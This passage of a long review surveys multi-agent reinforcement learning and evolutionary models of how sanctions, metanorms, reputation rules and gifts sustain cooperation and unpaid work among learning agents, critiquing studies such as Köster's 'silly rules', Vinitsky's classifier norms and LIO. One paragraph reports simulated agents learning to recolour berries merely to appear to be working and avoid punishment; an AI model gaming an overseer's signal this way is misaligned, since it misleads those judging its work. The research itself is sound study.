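The fine has to make up the difference between the cost of the work and the loss from leaving it undone. The work's benefit to the next player drops out of the equations, because that player receives it whether or not he then does his own part. Similarly, the soldiers' work is worth a great deal to their neighbours, but they accept little pay for it because they too would lose by stopping.

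The fine has to be much larger when the supervisor rarely catches defectors. In one example, the first role costs 50, later ones cost progressively less, and g is 48. An expected fine of just over 2 is enough to maintain full cooperation, but if the supervisor catches only one defector in a thousand, the actual fine has to exceed 2,000. At the same detection rate, it has to exceed 50,000 to make cooperation spread when almost everyone defects.

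The alternative is to fine the player in the first role whenever the chain fails, whoever was at fault. Nobody has to find out who caused the failure, since everyone can see that the product is missing. Japan uses a rule of this kind against illegal dumping of industrial waste. In the example above, a fine of just over 2 can then sustain cooperation, but only if nearly everyone cooperates at the start and the later roles have costs low enough that their players will do the work without a fine. If costs rise along the chain instead, punishing the first role achieves nothing.

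A uniform fine on actual defectors can also leave the highest-cost roles unfilled. In a chain of ten roles that cost 5, 10, 15, up to 50, with g at 3, an expected fine of 24 produces cooperation in the first four roles but not in the fifth, which costs 25. In *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional division of labour on a tree network*, Nirjhor and Nakamaru (2023) find the same pattern when the work branches. With an expected fine of 58, one branch finishes its task while another stops at a role that needs a fine of 61. Fining only the head of the organisation never makes full cooperation stable in the tree if every role is a dilemma.

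In these models, unlike in the settlement, a supervisor imposes the fines and no player receives the money. Players also cannot change roles and only choose whether to do their job or shirk it. The models still support setting sanctions separately for each role, as the evolved norms do, because the roles have different costs.

### Payments on the pasture

Results in the pasture were less clear-cut. When neither natural growth nor workers could restore the grass, no norm helped, and the searches that penalized rules ended with none. Under other conditions, the agents mostly learned to graze considerately, with a few greedy herders among them when natural growth was highest.

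Yaman and colleagues were surprised that some agents became workers even in the version where workers do nothing for the grass. They explain that a worker fills a cell that would otherwise hold another herder, so the other agents are in effect paying it to keep its animals off the pasture. All four norms listed for this version make both kinds of herder pay workers. Idle workers are also common in insect colonies, possibly for a different reason. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations that suggest selection can favour a surplus of labour.

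In the version where grass grows only in cells with workers, however, none of the ten listed norms mentions workers. The norms reward considerate herding, and according to the article the agents become mostly considerate herders, with some greedy ones, and use the grass sustainably. The model's growth equation should make this impossible, because no grass grows without workers and no agent has a reason to become one. Both results would make sense if the labels of the two versions had been swapped, because the norms would then reward workers where the grass depends on them and not where it grows by itself. The explanation about idle workers may therefore rest on a labelling error, and checking the released code could settle this.

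Many of the pasture norms also include a rule by which considerate herders encourage or discourage one another. When both have something to give, the two transfers cancel. But herders feed their animals from randomly chosen cells and sometimes find little, and a herder with nothing can receive from its neighbours without giving anything back. The rule therefore works as a kind of mutual insurance for these herders, which could keep their estimates of the value of being considerate from falling sharply after a bad step. It works equally well with gifts and with penalties, and the searches found both forms.

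### When simple norms are too simple

Yaman and colleagues repeated the searches with charges of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per rule. Higher charges produced shorter norms in every version. In the settlement without waste or attacks, norms averaged more than eight rules with no charge and one rule at a charge of 0.2. In the harder settlements, norms had about 2.5 to 3.5 rules at the highest charge.

Most of the extra rules seem to have been unnecessary. For the settlement with heavy waste, one norm that evolved without the charge has hunters give each other 6, which changes nothing when both can pay. But this norm and the other long norm listed for that version also have hunters pay cleaners 0.53 and 0.54, close to the amount in the short norms. In eight of the ten versions, the charge made no statistically significant difference to the average payoff.

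The two exceptions were on the pasture. In the version where workers supposedly have no effect, only 4 of the 30 searches that charged for rules found a norm that preserved the grass. In the version with moderate natural growth and moderate help from workers, 7 did. The charge made good norms harder to find, but the searches that succeeded did about as well as those without a charge.

The listed norms suggest why. In one successful norm, greedy herders pay each neighbouring worker 2.69, while considerate herders pay 2.52 and take 1.68 from greedy ones. A rule that made only considerate herders pay would drive them into greedy herding, which would ruin the pasture faster. The rules for workers help only in combination, but the search adds at most one rule at a time and never accepts a lower score. On a ruined pasture, deleting a rule raises the score by 0.2. A search can therefore delete every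 rule in a poor norm and then get stuck, because adding any single rule lowers the score by 0.2 and helps too little by itself to make up for that.

If simple norms survive because they are easier to learn, the same pressure could keep a group from ever finding a norm whose parts are useful only together. How serious this obstacle is depends on how the group searches for norms. A group that could copy a complete norm from its neighbours, or design several rules at once, would not have to pass through the intermediate stages in which the parts are useless.

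### Sanctions can support any role, including useless ones

All these results assume that agents sanction as the norm requires. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable norm can steer learning in any direction when sanctions are compulsory. For example, in a settlement that nobody attacks, a rule that hunters give soldiers 0.8 would earn a soldier with eight hunting neighbours 6.4 and leave each hunter with 5.2. Agents would learn to become soldiers even though the settlement needs none, and the group would have one fewer hunter for each soldier.

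Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson established the general point in their 1992 article "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". If people punish those who deviate from a custom, and also punish those who fail to punish, following the custom is the best choice for each of them. With large enough penalties, this is true of any custom, whether it helps or harms the group. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm persists, but not why the norm is good.

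In Yaman and colleagues' model, a search procedure selects the norms, keeping a new one only if it raises the group's score. The simulations therefore show that self-interested learners will fill badly paid roles under some norms, and that a procedure selecting for the group's average payoff can usually find such norms. They do not show whether groups of self-interested agents would arrive at these norms themselves or keep them.

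### Why would anyone keep paying?

As in the earlier example with foragers, each hunter would gain by withholding its payment to the cleaner, which is 0.6 here. Yaman and colleagues rule this out by assuming a metanorm. They cite laboratory experiments and ethnographic work in support, but not all of it is relevant. In one of the experiments, by Weber, Weisel and Gächter, people who contributed nothing still paid to punish. That suggests people punish of their own accord, but it doesn't show that groups penalise those who don't. A cited study of preschoolers is more relevant, because the children valued those who sanctioned non-cooperators, and such esteem could reward enforcement.

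The origin of a metanorm also needs explaining, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the difficulty. If punishing brings the punisher a net gain, it may spread at first, but in Boyd and Richerson's model it cannot exceed a modest frequency. If it brings a net loss, second-order free riders can exploit the punishers. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) starts from a related puzzle. People punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will never be repeated, although in existing models altruistic cooperation between non-relatives was stable only in small groups.

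Yaman and colleagues' answer is cultural group selection, which they regard as essential to their model. Other researchers dispute that cooperation in groups has to depend on it. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) agree that punishment may solve the puzzle but, as their title indicates, seek a solution without selection between groups. The search in Yaman and colleagues' simulations stands in for group selection. It cannot be evidence that group selection occurs, because it never lets a selfish change to the norm compete with the group's interest.

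If agents could choose whether to follow the evolved norms, those in which cleaners take their fee would probably last longer than those in which hunters give it, though cleaners would also profit by taking more than the norm allows. The rule against foraging is easier to sustain, because once everyone hunts there is hardly anyone left to sanction. Payments to cleaners never fade, so a hunter has the same reason to withhold 0.6 after a thousand steps as at the start.

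## Learning agents that choose whether to punish

Yaman and colleagues' agents have to sanction as the norm requires. In other researchers' simulations, punishing is an action like any other, so an agent tries it by chance and repeats it only if it gains by doing so. Most of these punishments destroy reward instead of moving it between agents. Agents learn to punish in these simulations, but almost always because the designer has made punishing benefit the punisher.

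### Early penalty actions

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues built an early example in 2017, a game in which agents gather apples. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, as Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien describe in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021). Firing takes time the agent could have spent gathering. It also leaves more apples for the agents that remain, so agents have a reason to fire at rivals that have done nothing wrong.

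Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave law-abiding agents a motive to act against violators. A detector identifies agents that break a rule, such as a limit on harvesting, and each law-abiding agent then learns from an altered reward:

altered reward = own reward − B × (average reward of the detected violators)

If B is 0.5, an agent will give up one unit of its own reward to reduce the violators' average reward by more than two units. The researchers assume that at least 80 per cent of agents obey the rules. In one experiment, they fixed eight of ten agents as law-abiding and compared what the other two earned by obeying and by violating. The boycott made obeying the more rewarding choice. But the eight enforcers could not choose whether to boycott, although each would have collected more apples, fish or timber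 by ignoring the violators.

Schmid and colleagues instead let agents benefit from punishing. Up to 128 agents play a public goods game. At each step, every agent simultaneously chooses whether to contribute and which action to penalise in a randomly assigned partner. If the partner takes that action, the agent gains the reward that the partner loses. Cooperation was low and unstable without penalties, but penalties raised it above 90 per cent in groups of 32, 64 and 128.

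Their figures for 64 agents suggest that this cooperation is fragile. By the end, about 50 agents contributed and penalised defection, about 10 contributed and penalised contributing, and about 4 defected and penalised contributing. With a penalty of 160 and only 4 defectors among its 63 possible partners, an agent that penalises defection collects about 10 per step, while one that penalises contributing collects about 150. Most agents had therefore settled on the choice that earned much less.

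They may have stayed there because the simulation gradually stops them from exploring. Schmid and colleagues suggest this for their two-player version, where behaviour settles even though they find no stable equilibrium. If the agents had kept exploring, more of them could have discovered that they benefit from penalising contributors, which would have made contributing less attractive. Rewarding punishment encourages agents to punish, but it doesn't direct them to punish the behaviour that harms the group.

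### A pointless taboo that helps agents learn

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for punishing another agent only if the target had broken a rule. Twelve agents, each controlled by its own neural network, learned together, with eight at a time foraging in a world with berries of 24 colours. They saw only the pixels of their surroundings and moved one square at a time. To punish another agent, they had to find it, approach it, aim and fire a beam.

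Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, any further berries it eats start earning it only 1 point each. Berries are plentiful, so agents do not compete for food, and an agent that eats poison harms only itself.

An agent that fires the beam loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. Köster and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, there are no taboos and punishing never earns points. In the second, the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The target still loses 35, so the pair together lose 20. When an agent hits an unmarked one, the pair lose 55. In the third condition, a harmless berry is also taboo, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly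 rule", and breaking it has the same consequences.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Eating a poisonous berry brings 4 points at once. The harm starts a hundred steps later, when each berry the agent eats becomes worth 3 points less, so two of them are enough to outweigh the original gain. Because the agent has eaten many other berries in between, its learning rule has little to connect the loss to the berry that caused it.

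With a taboo, the agents learned in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked neighbours. Firing indiscriminately gains points only if more than four in seven targets are marked, so the agents had to learn to tell the two apart. They then got better at catching marked neighbours, each of which earned them nearly as much as four berries. Finally, they began to avoid the taboo berry, because eating it now brought 4 points and a risk of losing 35 soon afterwards. Once the group catches more than about one violator in nine, eating the berry is worse than eating nothing.

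The harmless taboo speeds up this sequence because skill at punishing carries over from one taboo to another, while avoiding a berry has to be learned separately for each colour. A marked agent looks the same whichever taboo it has broken, so catching someone who ate the harmless berry is good practice for catching someone who ate the poisonous one. A second taboo produces more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice in punishing. As the group becomes better at catching violators, an agent that eats poison is penalised sooner and more reliably, which makes the poison easier to learn to avoid.

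The results fit this explanation. At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries and were punished more than agents with one. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid. They spent less time poisoned throughout. Among the 15 populations with a single taboo, those that punished more early in training also spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.5 and not quite statistically significant.

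A correlation like this could arise because some populations learn everything faster, so Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually. They took copies of agents from different points in training, put each in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent, and measured how long it took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos learned sooner to attack marked agents and avoid poisonous berries.

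The benefit to the group's total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and after correction for multiple comparisons the extra taboo raised total reward only in the third and fourth. They suggest that a useless rule itself lowers reward, or that agents avoid poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly. The experiment therefore supports extra rules as a training aid, but gives no reason to keep them once agents have learned to enforce the important one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, add that the effect can appear only in a model where enforcing and obeying are skills that take practice. Most game-theoretic models assume that a player who decides to punish can do so without practice.

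Agents here learn to punish because the researchers built a reward for punishing into the task. The researchers compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared which acts were unlawful and anyone could then take an outlaw's property. In both cases, a central party identifies the offence and individuals punish it for their own gain. Second-order free riding does not arise, because an agent that leaves a marked neighbour for someone else to punish gives up 15 points. Agents even have a reason to race one another, since the mark disappears after the first hit. The experiment can therefore show how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not why they would enforce it when punishing lowers their own reward.

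### Learning what the group disapproves of

In Köster and colleagues' world, the designer chooses the taboos and no agent has to do unrewarded work. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) drop both simplifications in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents have to learn from one another's behaviour what the group punishes, and they play games in which everyone depends on work that earns little reward.

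In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents live among 384 berry patches of three colours. An agent can replant a patch in another colour, but earns nothing for it. Each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as a field divided equally among three. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green or blue one, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for red or blue. Each agent would rather eat while others plant, and the two halves disagree about which colour to plant.

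The second game is a version of Clean Up, in which agents eat apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow faster if the agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution, so they have to agree on which kind to remove and find someone to do it.

In both games, agents can zap one another at short range. The attacker loses no points but can do nothing else that turn. The first hit marks the target and freezes it for 25 steps. If the target is hit again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points and leaves the game for another 25 steps. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, and the agent turns grey when it has been eating without working. Agents see these colours along with the rest of their surroundings.

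Vinitsky and colleagues compare ordinary learners with agents that have what they call a Classifier Norm Model. Each of these agents has a second neural network, the classifier, which learns from a public record of sanctions. The record covers every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, what the first agent saw and whether it fired. From this the classifier learns to predict whether the group would punish someone in a given situation. The agent then receives an internal bonus or penalty for its own zaps:

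| The agent's choice | Classifier predicts punishment | Classifier predicts no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Zap | +α | −β |
| Do not zap | 0 | 0 |

In Allelopathic Harvest, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, both a fraction of a berry's value. In Clean Up, α is 1 and β is 2, so a zap that agrees with the group counts as much in the agent's learning as an apple.

These bonuses create what the researchers call a bandwagon effect, in which a slight early tendency grows into a norm. This happens partly because the classifier trains on samples that give punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, so it predicts punishment wherever zaps are more common than average, even if most agents in that situation go unpunished. If agents happen to zap grey neighbours on 3 per cent of occasions and planters on 2 per cent, the classifier will learn that the group disapproves of grey agents. Because all the agents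 learn from the same record, their classifiers will mostly make the same predictions.

The agents now gain a little by zapping grey neighbours and lose by zapping planters, so the difference between 3 and 2 per cent widens. Grey agents spend more time frozen, which makes planting more attractive to them even though it is unpaid. The same process can lead agents to zap those with less common colours, so that they come to plant the same colour.

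Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up, groups with classifiers coordinated better and collected more reward than ordinary learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, more than half of their berries were one colour on average. The reward figures include losses from being zapped but not the internal bonuses. Agents with classifiers zapped about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so less zapping does not explain their higher reward. Ordinary learners zap for reasons such as keeping a rival from a berry, and their zapping supports any one kind of work less consistently.

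The process can settle on a bad norm because it does not compare norms. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. Some groups ended up with mostly blue fields. In an all-green field, green-lovers would get 2 points per berry instead of 1, and red-lovers would be no worse off. But if one agent starts planting green alone, other agents zap it, and its few green patches grow slowly.

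In this game, even the worst norm the group is likely to adopt, an all-blue field, is better than no coordination. If berries of each colour go to agents at random, the average berry is worth 1 point in an all-blue field and about 1.33 in an evenly mixed one. But the mixed field produces only a third as many berries, so it yields less than half as much reward. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that there may be other games in which their agents would always choose harmful or very unfair norms.

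Because agents judge one another by colour, they also have an incentive to appear to be working. In an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents learned to keep recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for free riders. The researchers removed this incentive by making agents less likely to turn grey when most berries are already one colour. In Clean Up, an agent that has just cleaned can eat 20 apples before it turns grey, so occasional cleaning is enough to avoid punishment.

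The norm also depends on agents remembering offences that have become rare. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier after a set point. When they kept training it in Clean Up, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that the classifier forgets how the group treats a behaviour once nobody does it, or that it learns from stray zaps at cooperators and starts to recommend more of them. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves also did worse, though still better than ordinary learners.

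Here the designer builds in the motive to punish, citing evidence that people are inclined to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, while the agents learn what counts as an offence. This differs from a metanorm because an agent that does not punish misses a bonus but loses nothing. The bonus still gives each agent a private reason to enforce the norm, so second-order free riding is weaker from the start. An agent without the bonus could spend its turns eating while the others kept the planters at work. All the agents in the groups studied had the bonus, so the results do not show whether such an agent would prosper, or what would happen if more agents like it joined.

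### When punishing wrongdoers costs the punisher

A more direct test is to change only the reward for punishing and see whether agents still punish. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) includes this comparison in a study of several social mechanisms. Agents in groups of five play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Agents keep the same partner for ten rounds and can punish after each round. Each agent uses separate neural networks to play the game, decide whether to punish and, in some versions, choose a partner.

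The researchers call punishment just if the target defected and unjust if it cooperated. A just punishment earns the punisher a reward, which they set at two levels:

| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just, with the lower reward | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Just, with the higher reward | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Unjust | −10 | −3 | −13 |

No population learned to punish or to cooperate with the lower reward for punishing, but every population learned to cooperate when that reward was five points higher. The increase was enough to turn a small loss per punishment into a small gain.

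This is strong evidence that ordinary reward learners don't solve the second-order free-rider problem by themselves, even when nobody else can do the punishing. In the version with third-party punishment, where agents outside a game punish those who played it, the simulation assigns one outsider to each player, so no other outsider can step in if that one does nothing. An outsider that punishes loses 3 points immediately, while any benefit comes later and goes largely to the target's other partners. Its rewards give it as little basis for linking punishment to this benefit as the settlement's agents have for linking cleaning to a better harvest.

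Each agent has a public reputation score that rises by 1 when it cooperates and by 2 when it punishes justly, and falls by 1 when it defects and by 3 when it punishes unjustly. In some versions, agents use these scores to choose partners, and those chosen by others play more games. In principle, extra games with good partners could make up for what an agent loses by punishing. With the lower reward, this was not enough. With the higher reward, agents did punish, but they learned to choose cooperators as partners without generally preferring punishers to non-punishers. A cooperator could therefore be nearly as popular without giving up reward to punish.

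All the other comparisons use the higher reward, so they test which kind of profitable punishment works best. Third-party punishment led to slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners. Combining the two led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But groups with direct punishment and no third-party punishment ended with the highest total reward, especially when agents could also choose partners.

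The losses in the table help to explain this reversal. An unjust punishment destroys 13 points and a just one only 1, so a group that keeps punishing cooperators can lose more than it gains from extra cooperation. In groups with direct punishment, unjust punishment was frequent and defection widespread until about episode 350 of 2,000. These groups had many defectors to practise on, so they also learned to tell just punishment from unjust. Groups with third-party punishment learned to cooperate sooner, saw fewer defectors and never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that these groups had too few examples to learn from. Direct punishment's advantage resembles that of the harmless taboo, which also gives agents more offences to practise on.

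Two features of the experiments make the ranking less certain. In the reported settings, agents still choose at random in at least a fifth of their decisions about punishment, which would produce some unjust punishment in any group. Agents with third-party punishment also see reputations when they play, while those with only direct punishment do not, because the researchers gave each kind the information that suited it best. The difference between profitable and unprofitable punishment is much larger than these effects and holds in every version.

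Profitable punishment also becomes less profitable as it succeeds. When most agents cooperate, punishers have few defectors to gain from, so they punish less and defection becomes attractive again. Dasgupta and Musolesi saw small cycles of this kind in groups with direct punishment and no choice of partners. The cycles disappeared when agents could choose partners, perhaps because defectors then lost chances to play as well as points.

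### Refusing to help as a sanction

The sanctions described so far take something away from the target, but an agent can also sanction another by refusing to help it. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, whereas refusing to help spares the agent the loss that helping would bring. However, others may mistake a justified refusal for selfishness. Researchers who work on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those with a good reputation, study rules for telling the two apart.

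In the basic model, an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A rule then labels the agent good or bad depending on what it did and on the partner's label. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) sets out four common rules. All of them approve of helping a good partner and disapprove of refusing one. They differ in how they judge an agent that meets a bad partner, and this turns out to matter a great deal for learning agents. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports an experiment with 500 Q-learners, which differ from the settlement's agents in keeping separate estimates for each situation and taking later rewards into account. Two of the four rules led to cooperation:

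| Rule | Label after helping a bad partner | Label after refusing a bad partner | Outcome among 500 Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | good | cooperation |
| Image Scoring | good | bad | defection |
| Shunning | bad | bad | defection |

The failure of Image Scoring, which looks only at what an agent did and not to whom, is a form of second-order free riding. Suppose that agents give and receive help once per step and value a reward in the next step at γ times its present worth. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c but loses its good label, and so misses a benefit worth γb in the next step. It will therefore help if γb is greater than c, or equivalently if

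γ > c/b

For example, if b is five times c, γ has to exceed 0.2. Under Image Scoring, refusing to help a bad partner also saves c and loses γb, so an agent patient enough to cooperate is unwilling to sanction. It helps everyone, including defectors, so defection becomes advantageous.

Stern Judging and Simple Standing avoid this by letting an agent refuse a bad partner without losing its good label. Under Stern Judging, an agent that helps a bad partner becomes bad itself and loses help in turn, so the rule also works as a metanorm that sanctions agents for failing to sanction. Unlike the metanorm in the public goods game, it does not require anyone to give up payoff for a second round of punishment. Shunning also fails, but because an agent can earn a good label only by helping a good partner, so an agent paired with a bad one becomes bad whatever it does. In a large population with random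 pairing, the share of good agents can then fall through mistakes and exploration but cannot recover.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that the condition γ > c/b holds more generally. When agents almost always observe their partners' reputations, eight cooperative strategies are stable if γ > c/b and the labelling rule suits the strategy. In the paper's simulations, agents that started as unconditional defectors could also learn each of these strategies.

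Earlier results were less encouraging. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a 2021 study found that Q-learners with public reputations cooperated only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave learners an extra internal reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi likewise found that reputation was not enough without punishment. Their result may conflict less with the newer ones than it seems to, because their agents lose reputation for defecting against any partner. Within the game itself, this rule is Image Scoring, which also failed in Chiva Gil's experiment.

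Chiva Gil attributes much of the remaining disagreement to the learning algorithm and to what agents can observe. Cooperation has a tipping point under the two successful rules, Stern Judging and Simple Standing. At first, agents that discriminate between good and bad partners compete with agents that always defect. Once enough agents discriminate, the rest quickly follow, and Stern Judging needs fewer of them than Simple Standing. Whether a population reaches the tipping point depends on how its agents learn. Randomness in the updates helped, as did a learning rate that accounts for how often an agent has tried each action. A given kind of agent can therefore have difficulty learning to cooperate even when cooperation would be stable once established.

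Q-learners under a suitable rule come closest to solving the second-order problem without a reward for punishing, because each agent has a selfish reason both to help and to refuse. The designer still supplies the rule, and a central system observes every encounter and assigns the labels without reducing any agent's reward. Chiva Gil plans to replace that system with agents that tell one another what they have seen, sometimes mistakenly or dishonestly. Agents would then have to do the observing and reporting themselves, and they might leave that work to others too.

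## Learning agents that give reward away

In Yaman and colleagues' settlement, the norm forces hunters to give reward to cleaners. Since 2020, researchers have also studied agents that can choose whether to give reward to others. If these agents have a "give" action but no other mechanism to support giving, they soon stop using it. They keep giving for longer when they can estimate how this will affect what the recipient learns, or when they commit to giving before the game starts.

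### Gifts from an agent's own reward and from an allowance

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added gifts to the apple-gathering game in which Perolat and colleagues' agents fired beams at their rivals. Ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. How fast apples grow back depends on how many are left nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Besides the beam that removes rivals, each agent has one that divides a gift of 1 equally among everyone it reaches. The gift can come from three sources:

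| Source of the gift | Giver loses | Recipients gain in total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 1 | 1 | none |
| Fixed allowance | 0 | 1 | 40 gifts per episode |
| Earned allowance | 0 | 1 | one gift for every two apples collected |

Gifts are zero-sum only when they come out of an agent's own reward. If agents have an allowance that they can spend only on gifts, each gift from it adds to the group's total reward. For a similar reason, the evolutionary model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) treats the giver's loss and the recipient's gain as separate quantities. The loss determines how far givers fall behind everyone else, and the group benefits only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

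Free gifts made almost no difference, although by that reasoning they should have worked best. Agents with either kind of allowance overharvested between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, just like agents that could not give at all, and their returns collapsed. When agents gave from their own reward, their returns dipped only briefly. They reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

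Generosity probably explains little of this. Agents act at random early in training, so they often give by accident, and an agent whose gifts come out of its own reward loses some whenever it does this with somebody in range. Lupu and Precup think these agents learned to remove their neighbours to avoid that loss. Every group eventually saved its apples by using the removal beam to limit the number of harvesters, and these agents had therefore become accurate with it before they needed it for that purpose. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more of their rivals out of play.

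Lupu and Precup also see some evidence that gifts encouraged restraint. When they switched off both beams in agents saved partway through training, those whose gifts had come out of their own reward harvested more sustainably for a while and sometimes left isolated apples alone. But these agents had trained with fewer active rivals, so an agent that spared an apple was more likely to benefit when apples grew back. That could have taught them restraint even without gifts. The agents also could not tell one another apart, which made it hard to reward a particular neighbour for holding back.

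Agents stopped giving gifts under all three arrangements. An agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none, and even a free gift takes up a turn it could spend gathering. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) removes the second obstacle by making the gift a separate decision alongside each ordinary action. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) objects that research on gifting treats gifts only as numbers added to a reward, and not as resources the recipient needs for its task. A cleaning tool, for example, would change what an agent can do as well as the reward it earns.

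### What a voluntary gift can change

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that selfish agents have no reason to give in a game that they play only once. All agents choose their moves and gifts at the same time, and each then receives

payoff from the game − own gift + average gift of the others

An agent gets more by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Adding gifts therefore doesn't change the game's Nash equilibria, at least those in which nobody randomises. If nobody cleans in the only equilibrium, voluntary gifts of this kind cannot add another.

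They can still affect which equilibrium agents reach when there are several. Wang and colleagues' main example is the Stag Hunt, in which two agents earn 2 each if both hunt, a forager always earns 1, and a lone hunter suffers a loss. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with both agents hunting when gifts were worth 10:

| Loss from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
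| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone was dangerous, but most runs still ended with both agents foraging. With four players and a loss of 6, gifts raised the success rate only from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement as insurance, because a gift can make up for the loss from hunting alone. In their game, however, the gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it raises the average payoff of both choices equally. In the paper's mathematical analysis, where agents learn from exact average payoffs, incoming gifts therefore favor neither choice, and any benefit must come from what the givers lose.

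That can happen because the learning rule strengthens an action more when the agent takes it often and when its reward is high compared with the agent's average. Early gifts lower that average so much that hunting and foraging without a gift both exceed it. An agent that already hunts more than it forages may then learn to hunt even more, even though foraging still earns more reward at that point. The evolved norms in the settlement work more directly, because they send reward only to agents that hunt.

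### Estimating what a payment will teach

To get the ground cleaned, agents have to give rewards that depend on cleaning. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why ordinary learners struggle to discover that giving such rewards is worthwhile. In its two-player Escape Room game, one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. An agent could give its partner 2 points for pulling the lever and still keep 8. But the partner learns to pull it only after being rewarded many times over many episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. The giver therefore learns that giving lowers its own reward before it can learn that giving gets the lever pulled.

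Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent two neural networks. One chooses the agent's actions and learns from all the reward the agent receives. The other takes in what the agent sees and what the others have just done, and sets a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and add the incentives they receive to their rewards from the game.
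2. Each agent updates its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts the incentives it gives so as to increase its own reward from the game.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus:

effect of the incentive on the giver's reward = effect of the incentive on the recipient's policy × effect of the recipient's policy on the giver's reward

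The giver knows how the recipient learns, so it can calculate how much further a slightly larger reward for cleaning would have shifted the recipient towards cleaning. It then uses the new episode to work out how much it gains when the recipient cleans more. The basic version requires givers to know the recipients' policies exactly. A decentralised version estimates those policies from behaviour, but givers must still know what the recipients observe and what rewards they receive. This version also solved the Escape Room, but more slowly.

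LIO penalizes the giver for incentives when it trains the network that sets them, but not when it trains the network that chooses the giver's actions. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) notes that these incentives do not come out of the giver's own reward. They are therefore not zero-sum transfers, and a harvesting agent learns as if it kept its whole harvest. The settlement's hunters, by contrast, learn from the reward they have left after giving some to the cleaners.

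Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a small version of Clean Up with two agents, where the game itself gives no reward for clearing waste. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and gave reward to the cleaner. Both agents had the same design, so their roles were not fixed in advance. Together they collected nearly as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise joint reward. Agents with an ordinary "give" action also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

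The researchers periodically paired the harvester with scripted partners to find out which behaviour it rewarded. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to a partner that cleared waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner rarely missed by then. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers may similarly have become worse at recognising rare offences.

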